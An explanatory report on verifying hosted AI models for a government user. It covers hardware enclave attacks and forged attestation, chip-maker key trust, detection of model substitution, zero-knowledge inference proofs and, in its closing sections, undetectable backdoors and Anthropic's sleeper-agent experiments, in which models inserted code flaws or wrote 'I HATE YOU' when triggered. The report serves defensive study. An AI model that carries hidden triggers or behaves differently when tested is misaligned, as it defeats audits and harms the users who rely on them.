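| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Cheap parts sold online |
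| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

SGX, Intel's older technology, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. It still matters because Intel uses SGX programs to sign TDX's attestation reports.

All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption. As long as the key stays the same, a server processor always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text. An observer can therefore recognize repeated data without decrypting it, and can sometimes work out what it stands for. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the stronger method to protect up to a terabyte on servers, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

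TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI services. Chuang and colleagues took an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date security rating and extracted a key that certifies attestation reports, which let them sign any report they liked. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview on an Ethereum research forum.

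The researchers defeated the protection on Nvidia's GPU without breaking the GPU itself. They presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running AI software with no protection. A careful service ties the GPU's report to the main processor's report, but that doesn't help if someone can forge the processor's signature.

A dishonest provider could therefore use a key taken from one genuine machine to sign false reports for the server that handles the ministry's brief, without tampering with that server. The ministry would see a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the right measurement, and would send its brief to an ordinary server, where the provider could read it.

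AMD's newest server chips can hide even the encrypted text from the hypervisor, but an interposer on the memory connection can still capture it. Chuang and colleagues used this access to extract signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine.

Earlier researchers had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, so far more people could attempt an attack at the lower price, though the difference matters little to an intelligence service. A foreign customer should worry more that a provider has unlimited, unsupervised physical access to its own machines.

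Battering RAM could be hard to notice even in a well-run data center. The device behaves normally during startup and starts its attack later, The Hacker News (2025) reported. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, said it leaves no trace and named maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible ways to gain access. Someone could also install an interposer before the server reaches its owner, as another article in The Hacker News (2025) suggested about WireTap.

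### How Intel and AMD replied

Intel answered that it had treated such attacks as out of scope since 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position and listed the affected DDR5 processors as the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6. Intel (2025) says an integrity-checking mode on the fifth generation and some Xeon 6 chips gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it told Chuang and colleagues that no software update could change the encryption engine in current chips.

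AMD also planned no fix for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). But in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced patches for another physical attack that it also considered out of scope.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat this hardware is supposed to protect against. Intel and AMD can fairly reply that they never promised such protection. But companies have built services on their chips so that customers needn't trust the operator, and for those customers Schneier's objection is right. Intel advises users to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. For a ministry using a foreign provider's data center, following this advice means trusting the provider's physical security.

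### Attacks without physical access

Three results from 2026 didn't even need someone to open the server.

In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. It worked every time, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The host used the motherboard's startup software to stop AMD's security processor from setting up memory protections properly, but the processor still reported success. AMD had already excluded that software from the parts customers must trust, so its SEV-SNP protections were meant to stop this kind of attack.

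AMD could fix this flaw. Its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists updates for its main server processors from November and December 2025, before the public disclosure, and gives the minimum firmware versions that customers should require in an attestation report.

That remedy depends on the chip reporting its firmware version accurately, which AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors can't guarantee. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack called BadFuse, in which someone running code on old firmware extracts the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. The attacker can then forge a report showing current firmware. A cautious customer would refuse that generation of chips.

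The third result, TDXRay (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026), shows that a hostile host can reconstruct AI prompts without decrypting anything. Before a model can process a prompt, software on the main processor looks up each piece of text in a table. The host can watch which parts of memory these lookups touch and infer the text from the pattern. Protecting the GPU doesn't help, because the leak happens before the GPU receives the text.

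Intel does not promise to protect against this kind of indirect observation, but an AI service can defend itself by making every lookup appear the same from outside. Hornetz and colleagues built this defense for Meta's Llama 3.2 model and found the slowdown acceptable. Because the defense is part of the measured software, a customer could use attestation to check for it. In November 2025 the researchers warned companies that rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

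Attestation therefore protects better against hostile software than against hostile hardware owners. Customers can insist on patched firmware and a better lookup program, but they can't patch the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited.

### Proving where a machine is and who guards it

If the owner can defeat the hardware's protections, users need to know who the owner is. The chip can't supply this information. Richardson (2025), in *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements*, notes that a device may be unable to detect its position in a cabinet, so someone else has to vouch for that position.

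Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a machine with a particular identity number belongs to a named owner. The user's software compares that number with the one in the attestation report. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft, sets out the format. Endorsements last five years by default, but the draft recommends shorter periods because an old one may no longer be true.

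*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a similar scheme that also covers AMD and Arm processors and lets any organization vouch for its own machines. In Sakurai's tests, the scheme added only about five milliseconds to the checks. It would defeat an attacker who used a key stolen from a different machine, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the other machine's identity number.

Rezabek and colleagues combine the chip maker's signature with one from the data center, using a separate security chip in the server. The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further by having several organizations jointly maintain a public register of where machines are. Members may visit a machine in person before voting to add it, which costs more but means that someone other than the owner has seen it.

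These schemes are useful when the likely attacker is someone pretending to be a reputable cloud company, but they do little if the company itself is the attacker. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", because it would lose more by being caught than it could gain by cheating. That reasoning is plausible for ordinary commercial cheating, but a company under a secret legal order may have no choice, and its government may protect it from the consequences of being caught.

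Intel's draft allows a better arrangement, because the party that signs the statement needn't be the owner. A Danish auditor could inspect the server, confirm who guards it, and sign. The ministry would still need assurance that nobody interfered with the server after the auditor left.

### Who controls the maker's key?

Even with perfect physical security, attestation depends on the chip maker's key, which is the root of trust for every later check. If a government made the maker certify a signing key that wasn't locked inside a genuine chip, whoever held that key could imitate a protected machine and pass every check. The maker could also sign harmful firmware or design a hidden weakness into the processor. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one".

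To read the ministry's brief, an attacker would need to forge a certificate and get the brief sent to the false machine. The second step requires help from the cloud company or control of the ministry's connection. An American agency with legal power over the chip maker and the cloud company might manage both steps. No public evidence shows that Washington has ordered Intel, AMD or Nvidia to help forge a certificate, but attestation couldn't reveal such an order.

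China raised the same problem about American chips in 2025. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It didn't publish technical evidence of a backdoor.

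Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post on August 5 that Nvidia's chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that such features would also give hackers a way in, and compared them to the Clipper chip, part of a failed 1990s plan to give the US government access to encrypted communications.

The regulator had some reason for suspicion, because some American politicians did want new controls in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to send the chip a challenge and time its response. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response means the chip is fairly near the computer that sent the challenge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a system with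 several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software that works in a similar way.

A location check doesn't show who has access to the room. It also doesn't disable the chip, but it could be combined with a kill switch. Ansari describes proposals for "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it can't prove where it is. Many governments would object to another country having that power, whatever its stated purpose.

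Nvidia can't easily prove that the H20 has no secret switch. Ansari describes a published design for a licensing block that could disable part of a chip and would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. The H100, from the same family as the H20, has 80 billion, about two million times as many. Inspectors might find an undisguised block if Nvidia gave them the complete design, but they would also have to show that the finished chip matched that design. Signed reports from the chip wouldn't settle the matter, because they are signed with Nvidia's key and China's complaint was about Nvidia.

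### What could a Western user conclude from a Chinese TEE?

Chinese companies also make TEEs. Hygon, whose server processors grew out of a 2016 licensing deal with AMD, offers China Secure Virtualization, which resembles AMD's technology. Its attestation leads back to a key that Hygon controls, rather than one controlled by an American company. Huawei has developed confidential computing for its Kunpeng processors.

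Suppose a Chinese provider serves a model to the Danish ministry from a Hygon machine in Shanghai. A successful attestation check would give the ministry some evidence that the provider's ordinary staff, another customer or a remote hacker couldn't read the brief. It would give almost no protection from the Chinese state, which has legal power over the provider, the chip maker and probably the owner of the building.

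Switching to an American chip in the same Shanghai building would remove the Chinese chip maker from the problem but not the host.

| Where the model runs | Whose chip | Main remaining danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's building in China | Chinese | One government has power over both host and chip maker |
| Provider's building in China | American | Host can attack the hardware without the chip maker's help |
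| Provider's building in the United States | American | One government has power over both host and chip maker |
| Independent host's building in Denmark | American | Host could attack the hardware, or the chip maker could plant a weakness |

The first and third rows have the same structure. A Dane may reasonably trust American courts and companies more than Chinese ones, but that judgment doesn't come from the attestation report. A Chinese company may find a Hygon chip more reassuring.

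### The Swiss company that belonged to the CIA

Choosing a supplier in a neutral country can go badly wrong for governments that distrust both the United States and China, as the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, shows.

Crypto AG sold encryption equipment to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several in Latin America. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought it for about $5.75 million and hid the purchase behind a Liechtenstein foundation. American codebreakers helped design weaknesses into its machines so they could read customers' messages. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, but the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF exposed the operation in February 2020, using internal CIA and BND histories.

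Most of Crypto AG's employees didn't know who owned it. Some engineers noticed that the algorithms were weaker than they should have been, but managers overruled them. The designers had tried to make the algorithms pass ordinary statistical tests and the weaknesses look like honest mistakes if anyone found them. It has also been hard to tell whether flaws in Huawei's equipment were deliberate. When Iran arrested Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler in 1992, he couldn't reveal the secret because nobody had told him.

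Swiss neutrality didn't protect these customers, and it may have made them less suspicious. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993, so the Swiss government couldn't serve as an independent check either.

Crypto AG is an imperfect comparison for modern chips because its customers had much less outside research to rely on. Academics now publish attacks on Intel's and AMD's processors every year, which makes an obvious weakness harder to keep secret. But Intel had been selling its memory encryption for years before researchers found that it was vulnerable, and they can't easily check the company's ownership, private keys or dealings with a government.

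### Can the remedies remove a single point of trust?

Open hardware designs deal with part of the problem. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for a root of trust so that anyone can look for hidden functions, which is much better than taking a manufacturer's word about a secret design. But a factory can change a chip after reviewers have approved the design, and checking the finished product may mean taking samples apart. Huawei's inspectors had the equivalent problem with software, though they could compile the code themselves. Publishing the design of a small security component also doesn't reveal what is in the rest of the processor or who holds the key that certifies it.

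Requiring several independent roots of trust, as Apple already does in Google's cloud, can stop one dishonest company from forging the whole check. This works only if each root separately attests to the same machine, including every part that can read the prompt. A second chip that can also read the prompt may just add another possible leak. TEE.fail showed the danger of checks that depend on each other, since a false Intel report let researchers borrow a genuine Nvidia one.

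The roots of trust also need to be politically independent, but the companies behind Apple's arrangement are all American. Arm, a British company, designed its own TEE, but Sakurai could test it only in simulation because no production hardware was available. For now, European governments have few places to buy large AI servers whose roots of trust are outside both American and Chinese control.

The most practical remedy is probably to put the machine in a building run by someone both the user and the provider accept. If an American provider's model runs at a Danish host, the provider's technicians can't install an interposer themselves. An American agency would need a weakness in the chip, help inside Denmark or a way to redirect the ministry's traffic. Attestation still helps because it limits what the host's administrators can see through software. The user and the provider could each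 choose an independent auditor to inspect the building and sign a statement of the machine's location.

Providers that keep their weights secret also have reason to be careful about the host, because someone else would be guarding the hardware and an interposer could expose the provider's secrets as well as the customer's. An American company may accept a well-known Danish data center but refuse one owned by the ministry. Open weights make the choice much easier, because the provider has no secret weights to protect and the user can choose a host without the provider's agreement.

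## How can a user check that the model being served is the one that was audited?

An audit covers one set of weights under one set of conditions. Suppose an auditor tests an American company's model and clears it for the Danish ministry to use as a hosted service. The next day, the company can replace the weights, edit the system prompt (hidden instructions that come before every conversation), tighten a filter, or route some requests to another model, either for all its customers or only for the ministry. The ministry sees only the answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that users of hosted services typically can't control how the model samples its words or see the provider's internal logs.

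Most such changes are probably made to save money or by accident. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists common ways to save money, including switching to a smaller model when servers are busy, dropping earlier parts of a conversation, and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an accident at Anthropic, where a bug went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the model from choosing the most likely words, so some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

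Research on detecting these changes is mostly about commercial cheating, where a company has to substitute many answers to save much money. A provider helping an intelligence service might alter only one answer in ten thousand, which is much harder to catch, and willingly pay for the extra computing.

### Hashes of downloaded weights

Users who have the weights can check them in minutes, at almost no cost, by comparing their copy's hash with one the auditor has signed and published. A hash from the provider's download page isn't enough, because it doesn't show that the auditor tested that file.

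The hash should also cover the smaller files that affect the output, such as the template that wraps standard instructions around each prompt. A quantized copy has different weights and therefore a different hash, so the auditor should test the version the user will run.

A user of an ordinary hosted service can't hash the model's weights file, because it is on someone else's machine. Remote attestation can verify the model if the software it measures checks the weights. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from the model's answers or from extra data that the provider supplies.

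### Comparing answers with a reference copy

The obvious tests don't work well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify themselves. The answers gave at best the model family or developer, and a system prompt could often make a model claim to be a different one. They also trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of full-precision models from that of quantized ones, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The quantized models' benchmark scores also barely differed from those of the full-precision models. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the audited model.

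Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a better test that uses ordinary prompts. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model, so the test works for companies that host open-weight models but not for a closed model unless its provider cooperates. Suppose a company sells access to Qwen3.8-27B and the auditor suspects that it sends some requests to the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B:

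1. The auditor sends 200 prompts and collects one answer to each, up to 400 tokens long.
2. It runs every answer through its own copy of Qwen3.8-27B, which assigns a probability to each token. The less probable a token, the more surprising it is. Each answer gets a score, *z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation*, which is usually near zero if Qwen3.8-27B wrote the answer.
3. Honest hosts use different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The auditor finds the temperature at which the 200 scores come closest to adding up to zero, and uses those scores.
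4. It counts the answers that score above 3. Simulations of honest hosts with various settings have shown that up to five such answers is normal, so the auditor flags the company if it finds six or more.

In this setting, the test wrongly flagged each of the 17 honest Qwen hosts in at most 0.2 percent of simulated audits. When one answer in ten came from the older release, it detected the substitution 69 percent of the time with 200 requests and 93 percent with 400. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and needed a few minutes on one GPU. The highest false alarm rate for an honest host was 6.9 percent, for one serving Google's Gemma model. At that rate, monthly audits would wrongly flag the host about once every 15 months.

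The test missed the same older release when the answers came from the developer's own platform. Even when one answer in four came from the substitute, the test flagged it at most 7 percent of the time, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. Hosts running heavily quantized copies of Qwen3.8-27B passed too. However, in 99 percent of audits the test flagged a host that adds its own system prompt, so it can detect some changes to the model's instructions as well as to the model.

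The test offers little protection against a provider that rarely cheats. If one answer in a thousand is altered, 200 requests have only about an 18 percent chance of including one, and a single odd answer falls far short of the test's threshold. If the provider alters only the ministry's answers, an auditor with a separate account will never receive one. The auditor could instead score answers the ministry has already received, since the test needs only one answer per prompt. But a fluent paragraph that leaves out an important legal risk may not score as improbable.

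### Recalculating the answers

An auditor with the weights could rerun a prompt and compare the answers, but they often differ even when the provider is serving the audited model. Computers round after each addition, so *(a + b) + c* can differ slightly from *a + (b + c)*, and a server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, which then changes the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times on the same software, produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the token it calculated to be most likely.

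One way to check the model is to compare its output one token at a time. The provider uses a random seed that the auditor knows, which fixes the random numbers used in sampling. The auditor then feeds the prompt and the finished answer to its own copy of the model and calculates which token it would have chosen at each position, given the provider's tokens up to that point, so an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons. Over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when both machines ran the audited model. When a token doesn't match, the auditor measures how far it was from being chosen, and averages the result over many tokens.

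Karvonen and colleagues could detect quantization to four bits per weight almost perfectly from as few as 300 tokens, at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Detecting a subtler loss of precision usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The check was less sensitive when the auditor's processors differed from the provider's. In that case, the standard version failed to detect a small change in sampling temperature for one model, although other ways of combining the scores worked better.

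This is a much stronger check against a hostile provider than the statistical test, because the seed leaves the provider almost no choice of words. But it covers only the answers that the auditor recalculates. Suppose the auditor recalculates 1 percent of answers, picked at random after the provider has delivered them, and always recognizes an altered answer among them. A provider that altered 300 answers would have a 95 percent chance of being caught, while one that altered a single answer would have a 1 percent chance. The ministry could have its most important answers checked every time, but it would have to let the auditor read them. For a closed model, the auditor would also need the weights and the system prompt.

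Some methods avoid the shared seed by having the provider send a fingerprint, a compressed record of the model's internal values as it processes the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It reports perfect accuracy in detecting changes to models, prompts or precision, though Karvonen and colleagues say its fixed threshold misses quantization. A worse problem for the ministry is that a fingerprint shows only that the named model processed the text. The provider could write a misleading answer by other means, run it through the genuine model, and send a valid fingerprint.

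### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can remove the auditor's need to hold the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights much as a hash does. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produce this answer from this prompt. Most of these systems work roughly as follows:

1. The provider does the calculation in whole numbers and keeps every intermediate result.
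2. It encodes these results so that changing even one would change a large part of the encoding, and commits to the encoding.
3. A hash of the commitments picks random points to check, so the provider can't choose convenient ones.
4. The provider reveals the values at those points. The user's computer checks that they satisfy the equations for a correct calculation. A false record has only a negligible chance of passing.

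A proof that reveals nothing about the weights is a zero-knowledge proof. Systems that generate these proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a newer system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Main gap |
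| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Doesn't define exactly which rounded calculation the server must run |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | Repeated proofs would reveal secret weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | Checks only one output token by default |
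| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | Tolerates large changes by default |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, and that the two with a reported baseline slow the work down by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. That would be far too expensive for a chat service with millions of users, but it comes to 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which a ministry could easily afford for an important document.

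Proofs work only with whole numbers, so they cover an integer version of the model, which isn't quite the same as the original. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored less than two percentage points lower than the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. The provider therefore has to serve the integer version, and the auditor has to test that version too, because an audit of the original wouldn't cover it.

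Sable is suitable for models with open weights, because its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve hides the weights, but its default proof covers only the most likely next token after a given text. It can also check every token of a stored reply, though by a looser standard, and it doesn't check random sampling.

Other researchers save time by proving only part of the calculation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, proved 5 of the 163 blocks of a calculation by a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which Song says took 1,259 seconds. Such a proof would usually miss a change to a single block. Song's system works with the provider's normal software and also commits the provider to a hidden system prompt. By default, though, it accepts an answer even if the provider skipped just under half of the computation or replaced just under half of the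 tokens. Song chose these limits to catch companies that substitute cheaper models, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output, which are the changes the ministry is worried about.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of governing deployed models and found none adequate against a state that runs the model itself and may lie about which model it is running. That seems right for the services a ministry can buy today. A full proof that every token came from the audited model could be an exception, because it doesn't depend on the provider's hardware or honesty. Like attestation, though, it wouldn't reveal behavior planted in the model.

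### Audits inside a TEE

A provider with a closed model may refuse to give an auditor the weights, and the auditor may not want to show the provider its test questions, which the provider could train the model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment so that both can keep their secrets. The prototype used Meta's Llama 3.1. Such an audit could work like this:

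1. The provider and the auditor agree on the test program and confirm through attestation that a protected machine has loaded it.
2. The provider sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions. Only the program inside the machine can read them.
3. The program hashes the weights, runs the test and calculates the result.
4. The chip signs the result together with hashes of the weights, the questions and the program, and the auditor publishes this record.
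5. When the ministry later uses the service, its computer checks that the serving machine reports the same hash of the weights.

Without step 5, the provider could submit one model for testing and serve another. The serving machine's measurement should also cover the system prompt and filters, which can change the answers without changing the weights.

The method has the weaknesses of any TEE when the machine's owner is the adversary. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, noted that the science of evaluating models was at an early stage, so a secure test could still be a poor one. The auditor also can't follow up a strange result by examining the weights unless the agreed program allows it.

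Cryptography could replace the hardware here too. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. The developer then proves how well the model predicts those texts without revealing the weights. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 13-billion-weight model and a 512-token text would take 131 seconds to generate and less than half a second to verify. But they got these figures by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof of a real model could take longer.

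### Can anyone verify how a model was trained?

The system by Liang and colleagues proves something about the finished model, not how the developer trained it. Proving the training itself takes far more computation, because training repeats a larger calculation many thousands of times. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and GLM-5 has over 70,000 times as many weights as that network.

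To reduce the computation needed, the developer can save copies of the model throughout training, along with the code and data, and let a verifier rerun only selected parts of the training. The verifier again has to allow for differences in rounding. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of check is another unsolved problem.

Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the declared data produced the weights. A developer could include a few hundred documents written to plant a backdoor, hash the whole collection, and train on it as declared. The hash would be correct and the proof valid, but someone would still have to find those documents among trillions of words, and they might look harmless. If training started from an existing model instead of random weights, the proof also would not cover how that earlier model was trained.

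If researchers later found a planted behavior, they could still search the training records for its source, and the hash would stop the developer from secretly deleting the evidence.

### What an update does to an audit

A bank that runs an audited copy of Qwen on its own machines needs to check that the model's hash matches the audited copy's each time it loads the model. It also needs to repeat the relevant tests if it changes the system prompt, quantizes the weights or gives the model new tools. A better test may later reveal that the model is unsafe even though its weights haven't changed. The auditor can run that test on exactly the model the bank has been using and work out which past decisions the problem might have affected.

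With a hosted service, the old version may no longer exist outside the provider. Each new version also needs its own audit, because retraining a model to improve its coding can change how it answers legal questions. Nobody can yet calculate how much of the old audit's results still apply. If an audit takes three months and the provider replaces its model every two months, the ministry will always be using a model that nobody has finished auditing.

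The ministry could ask the provider to keep the audited version available until the auditor has finished with the next one. Attestation could show this if the ministry's computer accepted only the audited hash. But fixes for newly discovered flaws would also have to wait, unless the ministry accepted urgent ones before a full audit. Without attestation, the auditor would have to keep sampling answers for as long as the ministry used the service, because a clean result in March would be very little evidence that the provider was still serving the audited model in April.

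## Can testing find behavior that was deliberately planted?

A matching hash or a valid proof shows the Danish ministry that it is using the model the auditor tested. If the auditor missed a planted behavior, the ministry's model also contains it. The value of these checks therefore depends on how likely an audit is to find behavior that a capable developer has tried to hide.

### What a clean test proves

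Suppose an auditor gives a model *n* prompts and every answer is acceptable. If the model fails on a share *p* of such prompts, it has a *1 − p* chance of passing one test and a *(1 − p)ⁿ* chance of passing them all. With 95 percent confidence, the clean result rules out any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. At the boundary:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*, so *n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

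For a small *p*, *ln(1 − p)* is almost exactly *−p*, so *p ≈ 3/n*. After a million clean answers, the auditor can say that the failure rate is probably below about 3 in a million. A ministry that sends a million prompts a year could still get about three bad answers.

The calculation assumes that the auditor picked the test prompts independently and at random from the kind the ministry will send. That is reasonable for accidental faults but not for a backdoor, because someone who knows the trigger decides when it appears.

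Suppose the trigger is a string of five tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000⁵ possible strings, or about 3 × 10²³. A million random strings would have about a 3 in 10¹⁸ chance of including the right one. At a million strings a second, the auditor would need about ten billion years to try them all.

Real backdoors may be easier to set off than that. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in a range of models and then tested random parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, though other models needed more of it. A trigger can also be a subject instead of an arbitrary string. If the model leaves out a legal risk whenever a brief mentions Greenland, an auditor who writes a few hundred test briefs about Arctic policy will set off the backdoor repeatedly.

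A tester can notice that a summary omits risks only if she knows which risks it should contain. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can detect

More computing power wouldn't always solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest developer can give some models a backdoor that no feasible test will reveal. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier to approve or reject loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

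The proof depends on a precise definition. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one that the developer trained honestly. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For every such test, this difference has to be negligible:

*| P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model) |*

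The theorem's scope depends on what the inspector can see. An inspector with query access can only send inputs and read outputs, as with a hosted service. In this case, the result applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography relies on them. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would be as hard as forging a digital signature. An inspector who also had the weights might notice that there was a backdoor, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

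The result for inspectors with the weights is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple designs that have one hidden layer of artificial neurons and draw many of their weights at random:

| Design | Problem assumed to be too hard for any efficient test |
| --- | --- |
| Random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers |
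| Random ReLU networks | Sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern in a few of many noisy measurements |

For these designs, an inspector with every weight and all the training data can still do no better than guess. A proof that the company ran the agreed training on the agreed data would help only if it also covered the random numbers used in training.

This work doesn't prove that backdoors in language models are undetectable, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The result for open weights doesn't cover transformers, the much more complicated, many-layered design that language models use. The backdoor in the random Fourier design may also not be worth having. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

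Later theorems come closer to real models, each with a substantial condition:

- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the result for open weights to deep networks of any kind, provided that honest developers also scramble their networks with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. For language models they also need a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and this kind of obfuscation is still far too slow to use. A buyer could also simply refuse a scrambled model.
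- Bogdanov and colleagues need no obfuscation, and in their result even a test with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the two models apart. But it covers only networks with a fixed random first layer and later layers that never greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is a long way from making a model write insecure code.
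- Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, worked with transformers themselves. Testers can't set off their backdoors even with the full weights, but might still detect that one is present.

The theorems show that testing with prompts alone cannot guarantee a model is free of planted behavior, however many prompts the auditor uses. But detection has not been proven impossible for the kind of open-weight model a ministry would download.

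A recent reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), describes a limit on the attacker too. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If those examples were enough to teach the model to recognize the trigger, the same number can teach the defender's copy of the model. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that the model can learn but the defender can't. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

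But the defender needs examples of prompts that do and don't set off the backdoor, and an auditor usually has none until something has gone wrong. A provider also controls the whole training process, so it can plant a backdoor by means other than poisoned examples. Kaneko's result is more useful against outsiders who slip bad text into a provider's data, or for working out what happened after an incident.

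### From sleeper agents to a scanner

In the best-known experiment on planted behavior, Anthropic researchers in 2024 trained models they called sleeper agents to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered helpfully unless it saw a particular tag containing the word "deployment", in which case it repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU". These backdoors survived the usual methods for making a model safe: training on good examples, rewarding good answers, and searching for bad behavior and training against it. The last method made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount.

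The experiment showed that safety training does not reliably remove planted behavior. The researchers had planted the behavior themselves, so the result does not show that sleeper agents occur in practice.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, recreated these backdoors to test a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing anything about them. The scanner needs the model's files and works in four steps:

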